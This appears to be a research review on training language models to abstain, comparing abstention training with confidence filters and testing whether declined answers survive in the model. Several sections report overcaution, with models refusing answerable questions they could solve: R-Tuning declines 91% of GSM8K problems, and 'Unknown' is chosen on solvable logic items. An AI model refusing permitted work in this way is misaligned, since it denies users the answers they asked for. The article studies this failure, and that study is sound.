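*Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its average reward is highest, at *q*², when its reported confidence *c* equals *q*. Better answers and more accurate confidence reports therefore both raise the reward. The method is selective answering with a trained confidence score.

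Wu and colleagues' main result is how much the ratio of right to wrong answers, each averaged over all thresholds, improves on the ratio when the model answers everything. This differs from both attempted-answer and overall accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio grew about 2.2-fold and 1.2-fold, respectively. For a model that started with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these improvements would raise accuracy on attempted questions from 50% to 69% and 55%. The score measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a small model can beat a larger one while answering fewer questions correctly.

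### Training on questions with missing information

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as a mathematics problem with an undefined variable. The model learned first from written examples and then from rewards. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Abstaining on an answerable question that was too hard for the model therefore scored worse than answering it wrongly, so this training differs from teaching a model the limits of its knowledge.

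On the answerable questions in the researchers' own test, the model's overall accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. It abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%, and on 68.1% of unanswerable ones, up from 9.4%.

The control, trained without unanswerable questions, again did better on overall accuracy. It got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and almost never abstained. Its attempted-answer accuracy was about 68%, so roughly two-thirds of the rise on that measure occurred without abstention training. On another benchmark, Abstain-QA, abstention training raised overall accuracy only from 52.9% to 53.3%.

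When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, abstentions on those questions rose to 36.2% and overall accuracy fell to 46.1%, below that of the original model. The model gave 11 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but this loss did not show in its accuracy on attempted answers, which stayed at about 72%.

### The common cost in right answers

Every comparison with an accuracy-only control shows the same trade-off. The table gives the change per 100 questions when a model trains with an abstention reward instead of for accuracy alone. The figures for reinforced hesitation use λ = 1, and those for Abstain-R1 cover only the answerable questions.

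| Training and test | Fewer wrong answers | Fewer right answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Qwen without documents | 57.7 | 10.0 |
| TruthRL, Llama without documents | 42.8 | 5.7 |
| TruthRL, Qwen with documents | 35.5 | 10.3 |
| TruthRL, Llama with documents | 28.9 | 7.8 |
| UCPO, Llama on mathematics | 37.9 | 1.1 |
| UCPO, Llama on multiple choice | 33.8 | 13.6 |
| UCPO, Qwen3 on mathematics | 5.2 | 1.8 |
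| UCPO, Qwen3 on multiple choice | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Reinforced hesitation, logic puzzles | about 12 | about 6 |
| Reinforced hesitation, MATH | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |

The number of wrong answers removed for each right answer lost varies widely. UCPO removed about 35 with Llama on mathematics, where the model was usually wrong, but only 1.3 with Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions. Abstain-R1 lost slightly more right answers than it removed wrong ones, so its benefit has to come from the unanswerable questions.

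Overall accuracy rises relative to the original model in some studies and falls in others, mostly because the gain from accuracy training varies. That training alone added 14.5 points for Llama with documents and 18.7 for the Abstain-R1 model, enough to outweigh the right answers lost to abstention. In the other seven comparisons with the original model, it added less than 10 points, and the abstention-trained model gave fewer right answers.

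None of these controls withheld answers below a confidence threshold, which might have removed as many wrong answers at a lower cost.

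## Comparisons at equal answer rates

In the paper that introduced answering and distinguishing ability, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of abstention training (R-Tuning, UCPO and TruthRL) with confidence filters set to the same coverage. Filtering the untrained model's answers left fewer errors than R-Tuning or UCPO did. TruthRL did better than that filter, mainly because its answers were better, but it had no average advantage over a filtered model trained only for accuracy.

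### How the filters estimate confidence

A filter needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the score doesn't have to be a realistic probability. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves selective accuracy unchanged, so an overconfident score can still make a good filter.

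Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested four scores, all applied to a single answer per question.

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer. The models wrote out their reasoning first, so this score measures how predictable the answer is given that reasoning. If the reasoning concludes with a wrong date, that date will have a high probability, which may be why the score worked badly here.

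P(True) uses a second prompt, which presents the question with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The researchers sampled ten more responses to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If *p* is the share of samples in a group, then:

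semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *p* × ln *p*)

Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. A seven, two and one split among three meanings gives about 0.80, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The filter withholds the answers with the highest entropy. It cannot catch a mistake that the model makes in every sample, because the entropy is then 0.

The fourth score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations at the last token of the response. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers fitted the weights on the model's answers to training questions, labelled right or wrong, and left the language model unchanged. Running the probe takes little compute, but fitting it requires those labels. Semantic entropy can rank answers without labels but requires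 ten extra responses per question.

### Abstention training against filters

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a model built to reason at length before it answers. The researchers trained each model separately on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of short questions about entities of varying popularity, which gave nine pairs of model and dataset. Training used 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and 5,000 from PopQA, and the models answered from memory.

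The table shows the mean risk over the nine pairs, in percent. In each row, the filters answer as many questions as the abstention-trained model does. TruthRL uses its default reward of 0 for an abstention.

| Abstention training | Mean coverage | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
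| R-Tuning | 42.7 | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL | 55.8 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| UCPO | 41.4 | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

R-Tuning had a higher risk than the semantic-entropy filter in all nine pairs. Withholding the least consistent answers from the original model would have led to fewer errors for the same number of questions answered. The researchers tested the main form of R-Tuning and counted "I am unsure" as an abstention. They published separate results for answering correctly and choosing when to abstain only for TruthRL, so R-Tuning's higher risk could come from worse answers, badly chosen abstentions, or both.

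UCPO had a higher risk than the same filter in eight of nine pairs. Its worst result was with Qwen3 on PopQA, where it answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those wrong. With the semantic-entropy filter at the same coverage, 52% of the answers were wrong. The published figures imply that the original Qwen3 was wrong on about 78% of all PopQA questions, so UCPO did little better than abstaining at random. UCPO may have done poorly here because it learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, and a model that is usually wrong produces many such groups. Even without the two Qwen models' results on PopQA, UCPO's mean risk would be about 5 points above the filter's.

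TruthRL is the exception among the three, with a lower risk than the semantic-entropy filter on the untrained model in eight of nine pairs.

### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL's answering ability, its net gain in corrected answers per question answered, was positive in all nine pairs and averaged 5.07%. A filter has an answering ability of zero because it never changes an answer.

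TruthRL's advantage in distinguishing ability, the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong, depended on the filter it was compared with. TruthRL averaged 84.29%, compared with 84.64% for semantic entropy, 74.84% for P(True) and 59.47% for the log-probability filter. A comparison with the log-probability filter alone would have made TruthRL seem far better than filters in general at choosing when to abstain, but that filter sometimes did little better than withholding answers at random. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, 44% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with about 40% of all the model's answers.

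The next table gives the results for each pair, in percent. The last three columns show risk at TruthRL's coverage.

| Model and dataset | Coverage | TruthRL's answering ability | TruthRL | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 50.6 | 6.5 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 19.7 | 5.3 | 29.1 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
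| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 72.7 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 22.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 50.5 | 4.7 | 37.3 | 41.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 20.1 | 1.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 78.1 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 77.5 | 6.6 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama, PopQA | 43.4 | 9.1 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 90.1 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 10.8 |

TruthRL's risk was on average 4.4 points lower than the semantic-entropy filter's. According to the risk formula, TruthRL's better answers lowered risk by about 5.1 points, while its choice of which questions to decline raised risk by about 0.7 points.

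TruthRL and the filter have nearly equal distinguishing ability on average, but a small difference can matter at low coverage. Qwen3 leaves four PopQA questions unanswered for every one it answers, so each point of distinguishing ability changes the risk by about 4 points. TruthRL was one point behind the filter there, which raised its risk by more than its better answers lowered it.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a filter can match a model's own decisions. Language models given the option to abstain behaved as if they applied a threshold to an internal confidence signal, and confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations. If abstention training relies on the same signal, an external filter that uses it should withhold many of the same answers.

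### What accuracy training adds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether practice in answering could explain TruthRL's better answers. They trained the same models on the same questions with the binary reward, then filtered the models' answers, a method they call "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS).

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine pairs. With the probe as the filter, it lowered the mean risk at TruthRL's coverage from 31.46% to 26.04%, slightly below TruthRL's own 26.93%. Accuracy training was therefore enough to match TruthRL's risk, and there is no evidence in this experiment that learning to abstain further improved the answers.

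The choice of filter matters more after accuracy training, because the training can damage the model's own confidence signals. Llama's log-probabilities, P(True) scores and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking its answers, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe degraded less, because the researchers fitted a new one to the trained model. Accuracy training lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage, and the average reduction across all 90 was 3.55 points. The nine exceptions all used semantic entropy.

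The largest exception was Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions at 15% coverage, where accuracy training raised the risk with the semantic-entropy filter from 20% to 37%. Lowering coverage barely reduced the trained model's risk, which was only six points higher at 51% coverage. This is probably because accuracy training makes a model's repeated answers agree more often, so many questions tie at zero entropy, and the researchers broke ties at random. With a probe instead of semantic entropy, the same trained model's risk at 15% coverage was 24%.

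### How firm the TruthRL result is

The comparison between TruthRL and the accuracy-trained model with a probe is close. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstention (−0.5, 0 and 0.5), which gives 27 comparisons. The accuracy-trained model had the lower risk in 17 of them, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, its average advantage was only 0.17 points.

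Most of the 1.5-point advantage comes from Qwen3. The accuracy-trained Qwen3 had the lower risk in all nine of its comparisons, and its three results on PopQA account for about two-thirds of the total advantage. On Qwen2.5 and Llama, TruthRL had the lower risk in 10 of 18 comparisons and was ahead by 0.3 points on average. The researchers suggest that their method may suit reasoning models best because Qwen3 is the only reasoning model of the three, but one model is not enough evidence to establish that.

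The 27 comparisons are also not independent, since they reuse the same nine accuracy-trained models. Their results vary even at similar coverage. For Llama on PopQA, TruthRL's risk was 2.9 points lower than the filtered model's with the default reward (43% coverage) and 6.8 points higher with a reward of 0.5 (46% coverage). A difference of a few points in a single comparison could therefore come from variation between training runs.

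The filter also has the advantage of adjustable coverage, which the risk figures don't reflect. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine pairs. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage was highest when the reward for abstaining was highest, the opposite of what the reward should do.

For Qwen3, the researchers also fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL chose to give, so that more of them could be withheld. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination matched and sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model at low coverage, but did worse at coverage near TruthRL's own. On TriviaQA, the two were about equal. Abstention training may still help when a developer wants only the answers most likely to be correct.

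Work on logic puzzles and mathematics also provides evidence for this. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), Mohamadi and colleagues trained each model for a single wrong-answer penalty, and these models did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.

The grading probably did not bias the comparison. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 91% of 300 outputs. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it marked a correct answer wrong. It did so about equally often for the original, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so the true risks are probably lower than the published ones for all three. The comparison leaves out malformed responses, most of which came from the untrained models, so TruthRL's lead over filtering an untrained model could be larger in practice than the published 4.4 points.

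The experiment tested three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used only questions with short factual answers. Each model and probe was also trained on the same dataset its test questions came from, whereas a deployed model receives many kinds of questions.

### Filters on unfamiliar questions

To match coverage on a test set, the researchers could rank all the answers and keep the top ones, but a developer has to choose a threshold before the questions arrive. Moon tested the effect of changing the questions, using 12 openly available versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He converted their P(True) scores into probabilities using labelled questions. With labels from the test questions themselves, filtering answers at a threshold of 50% scored better than using a prompt with instructions to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". When the labels came from TriviaQA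 and the test questions from PopQA, filtering at a threshold of 75% scored worse than the prompt.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* is the closest to an independent replication of the main result. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four versions of Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain on TriviaQA. Separately, they left the original model unchanged and trained a selector, a second copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to predict whether a proposed answer was right.

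One reinforcement-trained version answered 31.0% of the test questions with a risk of 25.7%, while the selector released answers to 30.9% with a risk of 14.5%. These figures pool three training runs and two confidence thresholds, so coverage is matched only on average, but the gap of 11 points is large. Even the original model's P(True) score, calibrated on 500 labelled questions, did better than this version at the lower of the two thresholds, with a risk of 23.0% at 40.2% coverage.

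The small training runs weaken this study's evidence against abstention training. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and about 12,000 sampled responses, compared with about 400,000 responses per run on the larger datasets in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment. The selector learned from 2,000 questions. The reinforcement-trained models therefore had less opportunity to gain the better answers that made TruthRL competitive. The study does support the finding that a better confidence score makes a better filter. The selector and P(True) filtered the same set of answers, and at about 40% coverage their risks were 16.2% and 23.0%, respectively.

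The grader in that study required an exact match with a reference answer, so it marked some valid answers wrong. In a sample of 150 responses, a partial review by a human with help from ChatGPT found 40 correct answers among those marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage over P(True) on TriviaQA.

The selector did not transfer well to Natural Questions. It let through answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43.0% of those answers were wrong. A version trained with reinforcement learning answered 10.0% of the questions, and 48.5% of its answers were wrong. Under the study's scoring, both did worse than a system that abstains on every question.

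Some errors are hard for any filter to find, even on familiar questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers to which instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 95%, about a quarter of which were wrong. Withholding the least certain fifth raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for a 7B Mistral model and from 73.8% to 79.3% for an 8B Qwen model. A perfect filter withholding as many answers would have reached about 93% and 92%. The paper attributes the shortfall to instruction tuning, which makes the models nearly certain of right and wrong answers alike. The test excludes low-confidence answers, where errors are easiest to catch, so a filter applied to all questions should do better.

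### Training the confidence instead of the decision

Some newer methods train a model to report more useful confidence but keep the threshold separate from the model. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward based on the largest coverage that keeps risk within a chosen limit. During training, the method finds the threshold that gives this coverage for the model's current answers, then rewards each answer according to whether its confidence falls on the correct side of that threshold. It repeats this for several risk limits so that one model can serve users with different tolerances for error.

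*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compares RLEC, which sets the target confidence during training, with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence reports. On a 30B model, the two methods had similar risk at equal coverage, but RLEC could reach lower coverage, and therefore lower risk, when the target confidence was high.

### The precedent in image classification

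Researchers in image classification had the same argument several years earlier. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), Geifman and El-Yaniv argued for training a network to classify and reject images at the same time, with separate outputs for the class and for whether to accept the image. They reported the highest accuracy at a given abstention rate, and said that a filter added to an ordinary classifier could not benefit from joint training.

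Feng and colleagues (2023) disputed the explanation. They took networks of this kind and ranked the images by the highest class probability instead of by the output trained to reject. This gave better results at every coverage they tested. The gain came from the stronger classifier that joint training had produced, not from the output trained to reject.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) qualifies this result. It introduces a method that uses the class probabilities while training the rejection output. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, ranking by class probability again beat the trained rejection outputs. But on the larger ImageNet dataset, the new method's rejection output did much better than two older methods that ranked by class probability. The methods in the ImageNet comparison differ in both classifier and selector, so it doesn't show which caused the improvement.

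*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* criticises ranking images by class probability. A network computes these probabilities from raw scores, and multiplying all the raw scores by a constant can change which images look most certain without changing any predicted class. The paper proposes ranking images by margins between the raw scores instead.

Feng and colleagues could swap one selector for another because an image classifier computes a class for every image, including those it rejects. A language model that replies "I don't know" gives no answer to score, so running the same test on TruthRL or UCPO would first require eliciting the withheld answers from the model.

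## Whether withheld answers are still in the model

If researchers can recover a withheld answer from a model trained to say "I don't know", training only suppressed it. If every attempt to recover it fails, the model has probably forgotten it. In direct tests on a few models trained with reinforcement learning, researchers recovered most of the withheld answers. For supervised abstention training, the evidence is indirect.

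### How to tell suppression from forgetting

The test uses questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model declines. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the original model answers it correctly, but one correct answer may be a lucky guess. Researchers can instead ask the original model each question several times, keep the questions it reliably gets right, and then ask those once more to set a baseline. If the original model scores 95% on this last round, a trained model that has lost none of this knowledge should also score about 95% once it answers.

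Tests for withheld answers also need a control model, fine-tuned on the same questions with answers but no abstentions, because even this training can make a model lose correct answers, as Zhu and colleagues found. If the control also fails on a question, learning to abstain probably didn't cause the failure.

The most direct method is to ask again with abstention ruled out, either by demanding an answer or by blocking the tokens that begin a refusal. A right answer points to suppression, but it could be luck. Suppose that a question has *k* options, and that the model knows the answer to a share α of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. The share *P* that it gets right is then:

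*P* = α + (1 − α)/*k*, so α = (*kP* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

If a model is forced to answer four-option questions and gets 70% right, that implies it knew 60% of the answers, assuming it guessed at random on the rest. Lucky guesses are less likely on open questions, though a guess at a footballer's nationality will sometimes be right. A wrong answer is weak evidence of forgetting, because a different prompt might have produced the right one.

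Researchers can also sample many responses while still letting the model abstain. If most of the answers it does give are right, the model probably still holds the fact. A single right answer is weak evidence, because a model with a 2% chance of being right on each attempt has a 45% chance of giving at least one right answer in 30 attempts.

A third method is to fit a probe to the model's activations. When the model declines, it has written no answer for the probe to assess. Researchers can apply the probe to the activations at the end of the question, which may predict whether the model would be right but does not reveal its answer. They can also supply candidate answers and check whether the probe ranks the right one first. Even if it does, the probe may use information that the model cannot use when it writes a reply.

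Finally, researchers can briefly retrain the model on answers to unrelated questions. This data doesn't contain the missing facts, so any the model then recalls must still have been in its parameters. The original model needs the same retraining as a control, because practice in answering can improve recall on its own, as Zhu and colleagues' rehearsal experiment showed. If the model recalls none of the missing facts, the retraining may have been too short.

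### Direct tests of abstention-trained models

The clearest result comes from Che and colleagues' collapsed Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had almost stopped answering easy trivia questions but still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. Training had suppressed the answers with almost no forgetting. However, the collapse took only ten training steps, which left little time for forgetting, and the model answers this kind of question well. A longer run might do more damage, especially to facts that the model recalls less reliably.

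When Mohamadi and colleagues sampled their model repeatedly on logic puzzles, most of the answers it gave after first abstaining were right. This shows that the model kept the skill of solving the puzzles, but not that it was withholding a particular answer, because it can work out a puzzle afresh on each attempt.

A short search found no comparable test of a model with supervised abstention training, though suitable models are not hard to make. For example, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training three model families with CRaFT to compare the two kinds of refusal.

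There is some reason to expect the supervised recipe to suppress answers rather than erase them. It trains the model to answer unknown questions with "I don't know", so it doesn't teach a rival answer. But the updates change parameters that also store other facts, and the losses under ordinary fine-tuning show that this can do harm.

Some studies instead ask a different model the declined questions. Zeng and colleagues used a version trained for accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with retrieved documents, used the original versions of two abstention-trained models, which correctly answered 43.2% and 52.4% of the answerable questions that the trained versions declined. These figures show how often the models could answer those questions before abstention training, but not whether the training suppressed the answers or erased them.

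### Forcing released models to answer

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-asked questions that released models had declined to answer. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion that was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding a random word such as "Triangular" instead had nearly the same effect.

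The researchers then removed the third option and asked the declined problems again. The models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% from guessing. With two options, the formula above gives a known share of about 32%. This share ranged from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and problem set.

Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound, but this assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. A model with partial evidence that gave it a 66% chance on every problem would have the same forced accuracy without firmly knowing any of the answers.

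The second prompt also told the models to pay more attention and assured them that they could solve the problem by reasoning. With this new help, the models reasoned again, so some of the right answers may be new rather than recovered. The models were less likely to answer when given the original prompt again, which still allowed "Unknown". They chose "Unknown" three more times in a row on about two-thirds of the declined problems.

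Another difficulty is that "Unknown" could be the correct answer to these problems. The prompt offered it for conclusions that the facts left undetermined, so choosing it did not necessarily mean that the model didn't know the answer. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", at least 94.6% of the explanations cited the problem rather than the model's own ability. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model that had made an ordinary logical mistake would give the same explanation.

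The results may not apply to the public versions of the models either. A partner company ran the models on its own servers, and Ling and colleagues warn that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

### Where the network turns towards "Unknown"

If the models had worked out the right answer before choosing "Unknown", their written reasoning might contain it. Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to identify the conclusion of each piece of reasoning. On problems the models declined to answer, 40.6% of the conclusions matched the right answer and 37.4% matched the opposite one. The researchers acknowledge that this is not statistically different from an even split, so the written reasoning does not establish that the models had worked out the answer.

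They also examined the internal activations of Olmo-3-7B, an openly available model, using the logit lens. This technique applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which roughly indicates the word the model would predict if it stopped there. They measured the log-odds of "Unknown" against the other two answers, with and without "Unknown" as an option in the prompt. The table shows how much including the option raised the log-odds.

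| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Average over layers 26–33 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | +4.7 | +5.4 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | +13.9 | +11.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | +0.63 | +0.6 |

The sharp rise came only in the last eight of 33 layers. If the logarithms are natural, the option raised the odds of "Unknown" at the last layer by a factor of about 120,000 in the instruction-tuned version and 1.8 in the version trained only by reinforcement learning. Ling and colleagues conclude that the middle layers preserve the right answer and that later layers override it, mainly because of instruction tuning.

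The late rise in the odds of "Unknown" is well supported, but the claim that the model preserves its answer is an inference. The researchers tracked only the odds of "Unknown" and did not read "true" or "false" from the middle layers, which they describe as a natural next step. In the instruction-tuned version, the log-probability of "Unknown" differed by only 1.0 between problems that the model declined and problems that it got wrong even without the option to answer "Unknown", so it cannot identify which abstentions withhold a right answer.

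The size of the jump is also ambiguous. A model that follows instructions well should give almost no probability to a word outside the list of permitted answers. Adding the word to the list would then raise its odds enormously, even if the model still chose another answer. Some of the gap between the two training methods may therefore reflect how closely each version follows the list. The small shift after reinforcement learning also doesn't mean that rewarding abstention leaves known answers accessible, since Che and colleagues' models stopped giving answers they knew when trained with such a reward.

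### A default "can't answer" circuit

Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, suggests one way a model can hold an answer and still decline to give it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the model's activity down into "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and that is inhibited by features for familiar names and known answers.

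When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to his name inhibited the default of declining to answer, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers then weakened the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, which sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Underspecified". This weakened a signal that allows the model to answer, but did not remove the fact that Jordan played basketball. Abstention training could suppress answers in the same way if it strengthened the default or weakened the inhibition. This is a hypothesis, because Lindsey and colleagues studied one finished model and did not follow it through abstention training.

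Strengthening the same features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Overriding the refusal did not uncover a hidden answer because the model had none. Forced answers therefore count as recovered only if they are right more often than guesses would be.

The circuit can also respond to a familiar name when the model lacks the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline.

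Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

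### Right answers that a model rarely gives

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues drew 30 responses to each TriviaQA question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then picked one using a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, when asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe picked Blaenavon, which is the right answer.

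On questions where this model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe's choice was right 53% of the time. The model's standard answer, generated by taking the most probable token at each step, was right 11% of the time.

The table gives the study's percentage of right answers on questions that the models declined in at least half of the samples.

| Model | Standard answer | Random sample | Probe's choice |
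|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6 | 5 | 27 |

For more than a quarter of the questions that the instruction-tuned models usually declined, the probe could pick out a right answer from the samples. Some of its advantage may come from avoiding refusals rather than from recognising right answers. If 80% of the samples were refusals and 6% were right, then 30% of the non-refusals would be right, and choosing among them at random would do as well as the probe.

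These models had not been fine-tuned to abstain, and the probe could choose only among answers they had already produced. The probe also works less well before the model has produced an answer. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.85 using activations from the answer, but only 0.76 using activations from the end of the question.

A probe fitted on one kind of task may also fail on another. Orgad and colleagues found that probes fitted on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a score based on the model's output probabilities, except when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. A test of withheld trivia answers should therefore use a probe fitted on similar questions.

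### When fine-tuning removes "I don't know" instead

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which ordinary fine-tuning makes a model abstain less. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA made it much less likely to decline questions in FalseQA, a benchmark of questions with false premises.

After fine-tuning, a linear probe could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations at every layer. A probe fitted before fine-tuning also worked afterwards without adjustment. Shi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express this distinction, not its ability to recognise it.

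They offer rapid retraining as further evidence, since the model regained much of its tendency to decline questions within 60 training steps. But the retraining data contained "I don't know" examples, so retraining taught the behaviour that had disappeared. It is also unclear what recovered. In a longer comparison, training on such examples raised the FalseQA score from 56.5 to 68.6, but a model that declined every question would score about 67 if half the questions were unanswerable. The gap between the trained model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 points, so it had not become better at telling them apart.

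The paper's repair method resets selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. Across five benchmarks, it widened the average gap in refusal rates from 31 to 43 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%. Because the method restores parts of the original model, these results are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept the ability.

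The probe results make suppression more plausible in abstention training, because they show that fine-tuning can change a model's output while leaving related information in its activations. But the model could lose a particular withheld fact, such as a birthday, and still distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because that single distinction applies to thousands of questions.

Recognising a false premise is also different from lacking a fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B declined 96.6% of FalseQA questions after R-Tuning with "I don't know" targets, compared with 18.4% after fine-tuning on answers alone. This suggests that the two behaviours are related, but a model that had become more cautious in general could produce the same result. A closer counterpart to Shi and colleagues' experiment would be to retrain an abstention-trained model for 60 steps on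 answers to unrelated questions, then check whether the withheld answers return.

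## Mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge after abstention training

Abstention training on factual questions can leave a model's mathematics score intact or reduce it to nearly zero, depending on the training method. The score can fall because the model refuses solvable problems, gives worse answers, or both.

Off-target refusals are a realistic worry because trained abstention carries over to unfamiliar questions. Liang and colleagues found that their model also declined more unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a benchmark it was not trained on. The best way to test whether abstention training harms other abilities is therefore to use a task unlike the training questions. The earlier mathematics results for UCPO and reinforced hesitation don't provide this test, because those models were trained to abstain on mathematics.

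### Arithmetic after training on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the factual questions in CRAG and tested it on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives their results in percent, with attempted-answer accuracy calculated from the other columns.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 | 83.6 |
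| Fine-tuned on answers only | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned on its own reasoning, with abstentions | 79.5 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 80.2 |
| R-Tuning | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 | 27.3 |
| TruthRL | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 86.9 |

R-Tuning lowered the model's score by 80.6 points, apparently through both refusals and worse answers. The share due to each depends on the order of the calculation. If the model had kept its original skill and attempted a random 8.8% of the problems, it would have got about 7.4% right, which attributes 75.6 points of the loss to refusals and 5 to worse answers. If it had instead attempted every problem at its new success rate, it would have got 27.3% right, which attributes 55.7 points to worse answers and 24.9 to refusals. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing how the model would have done on the problems it declined.

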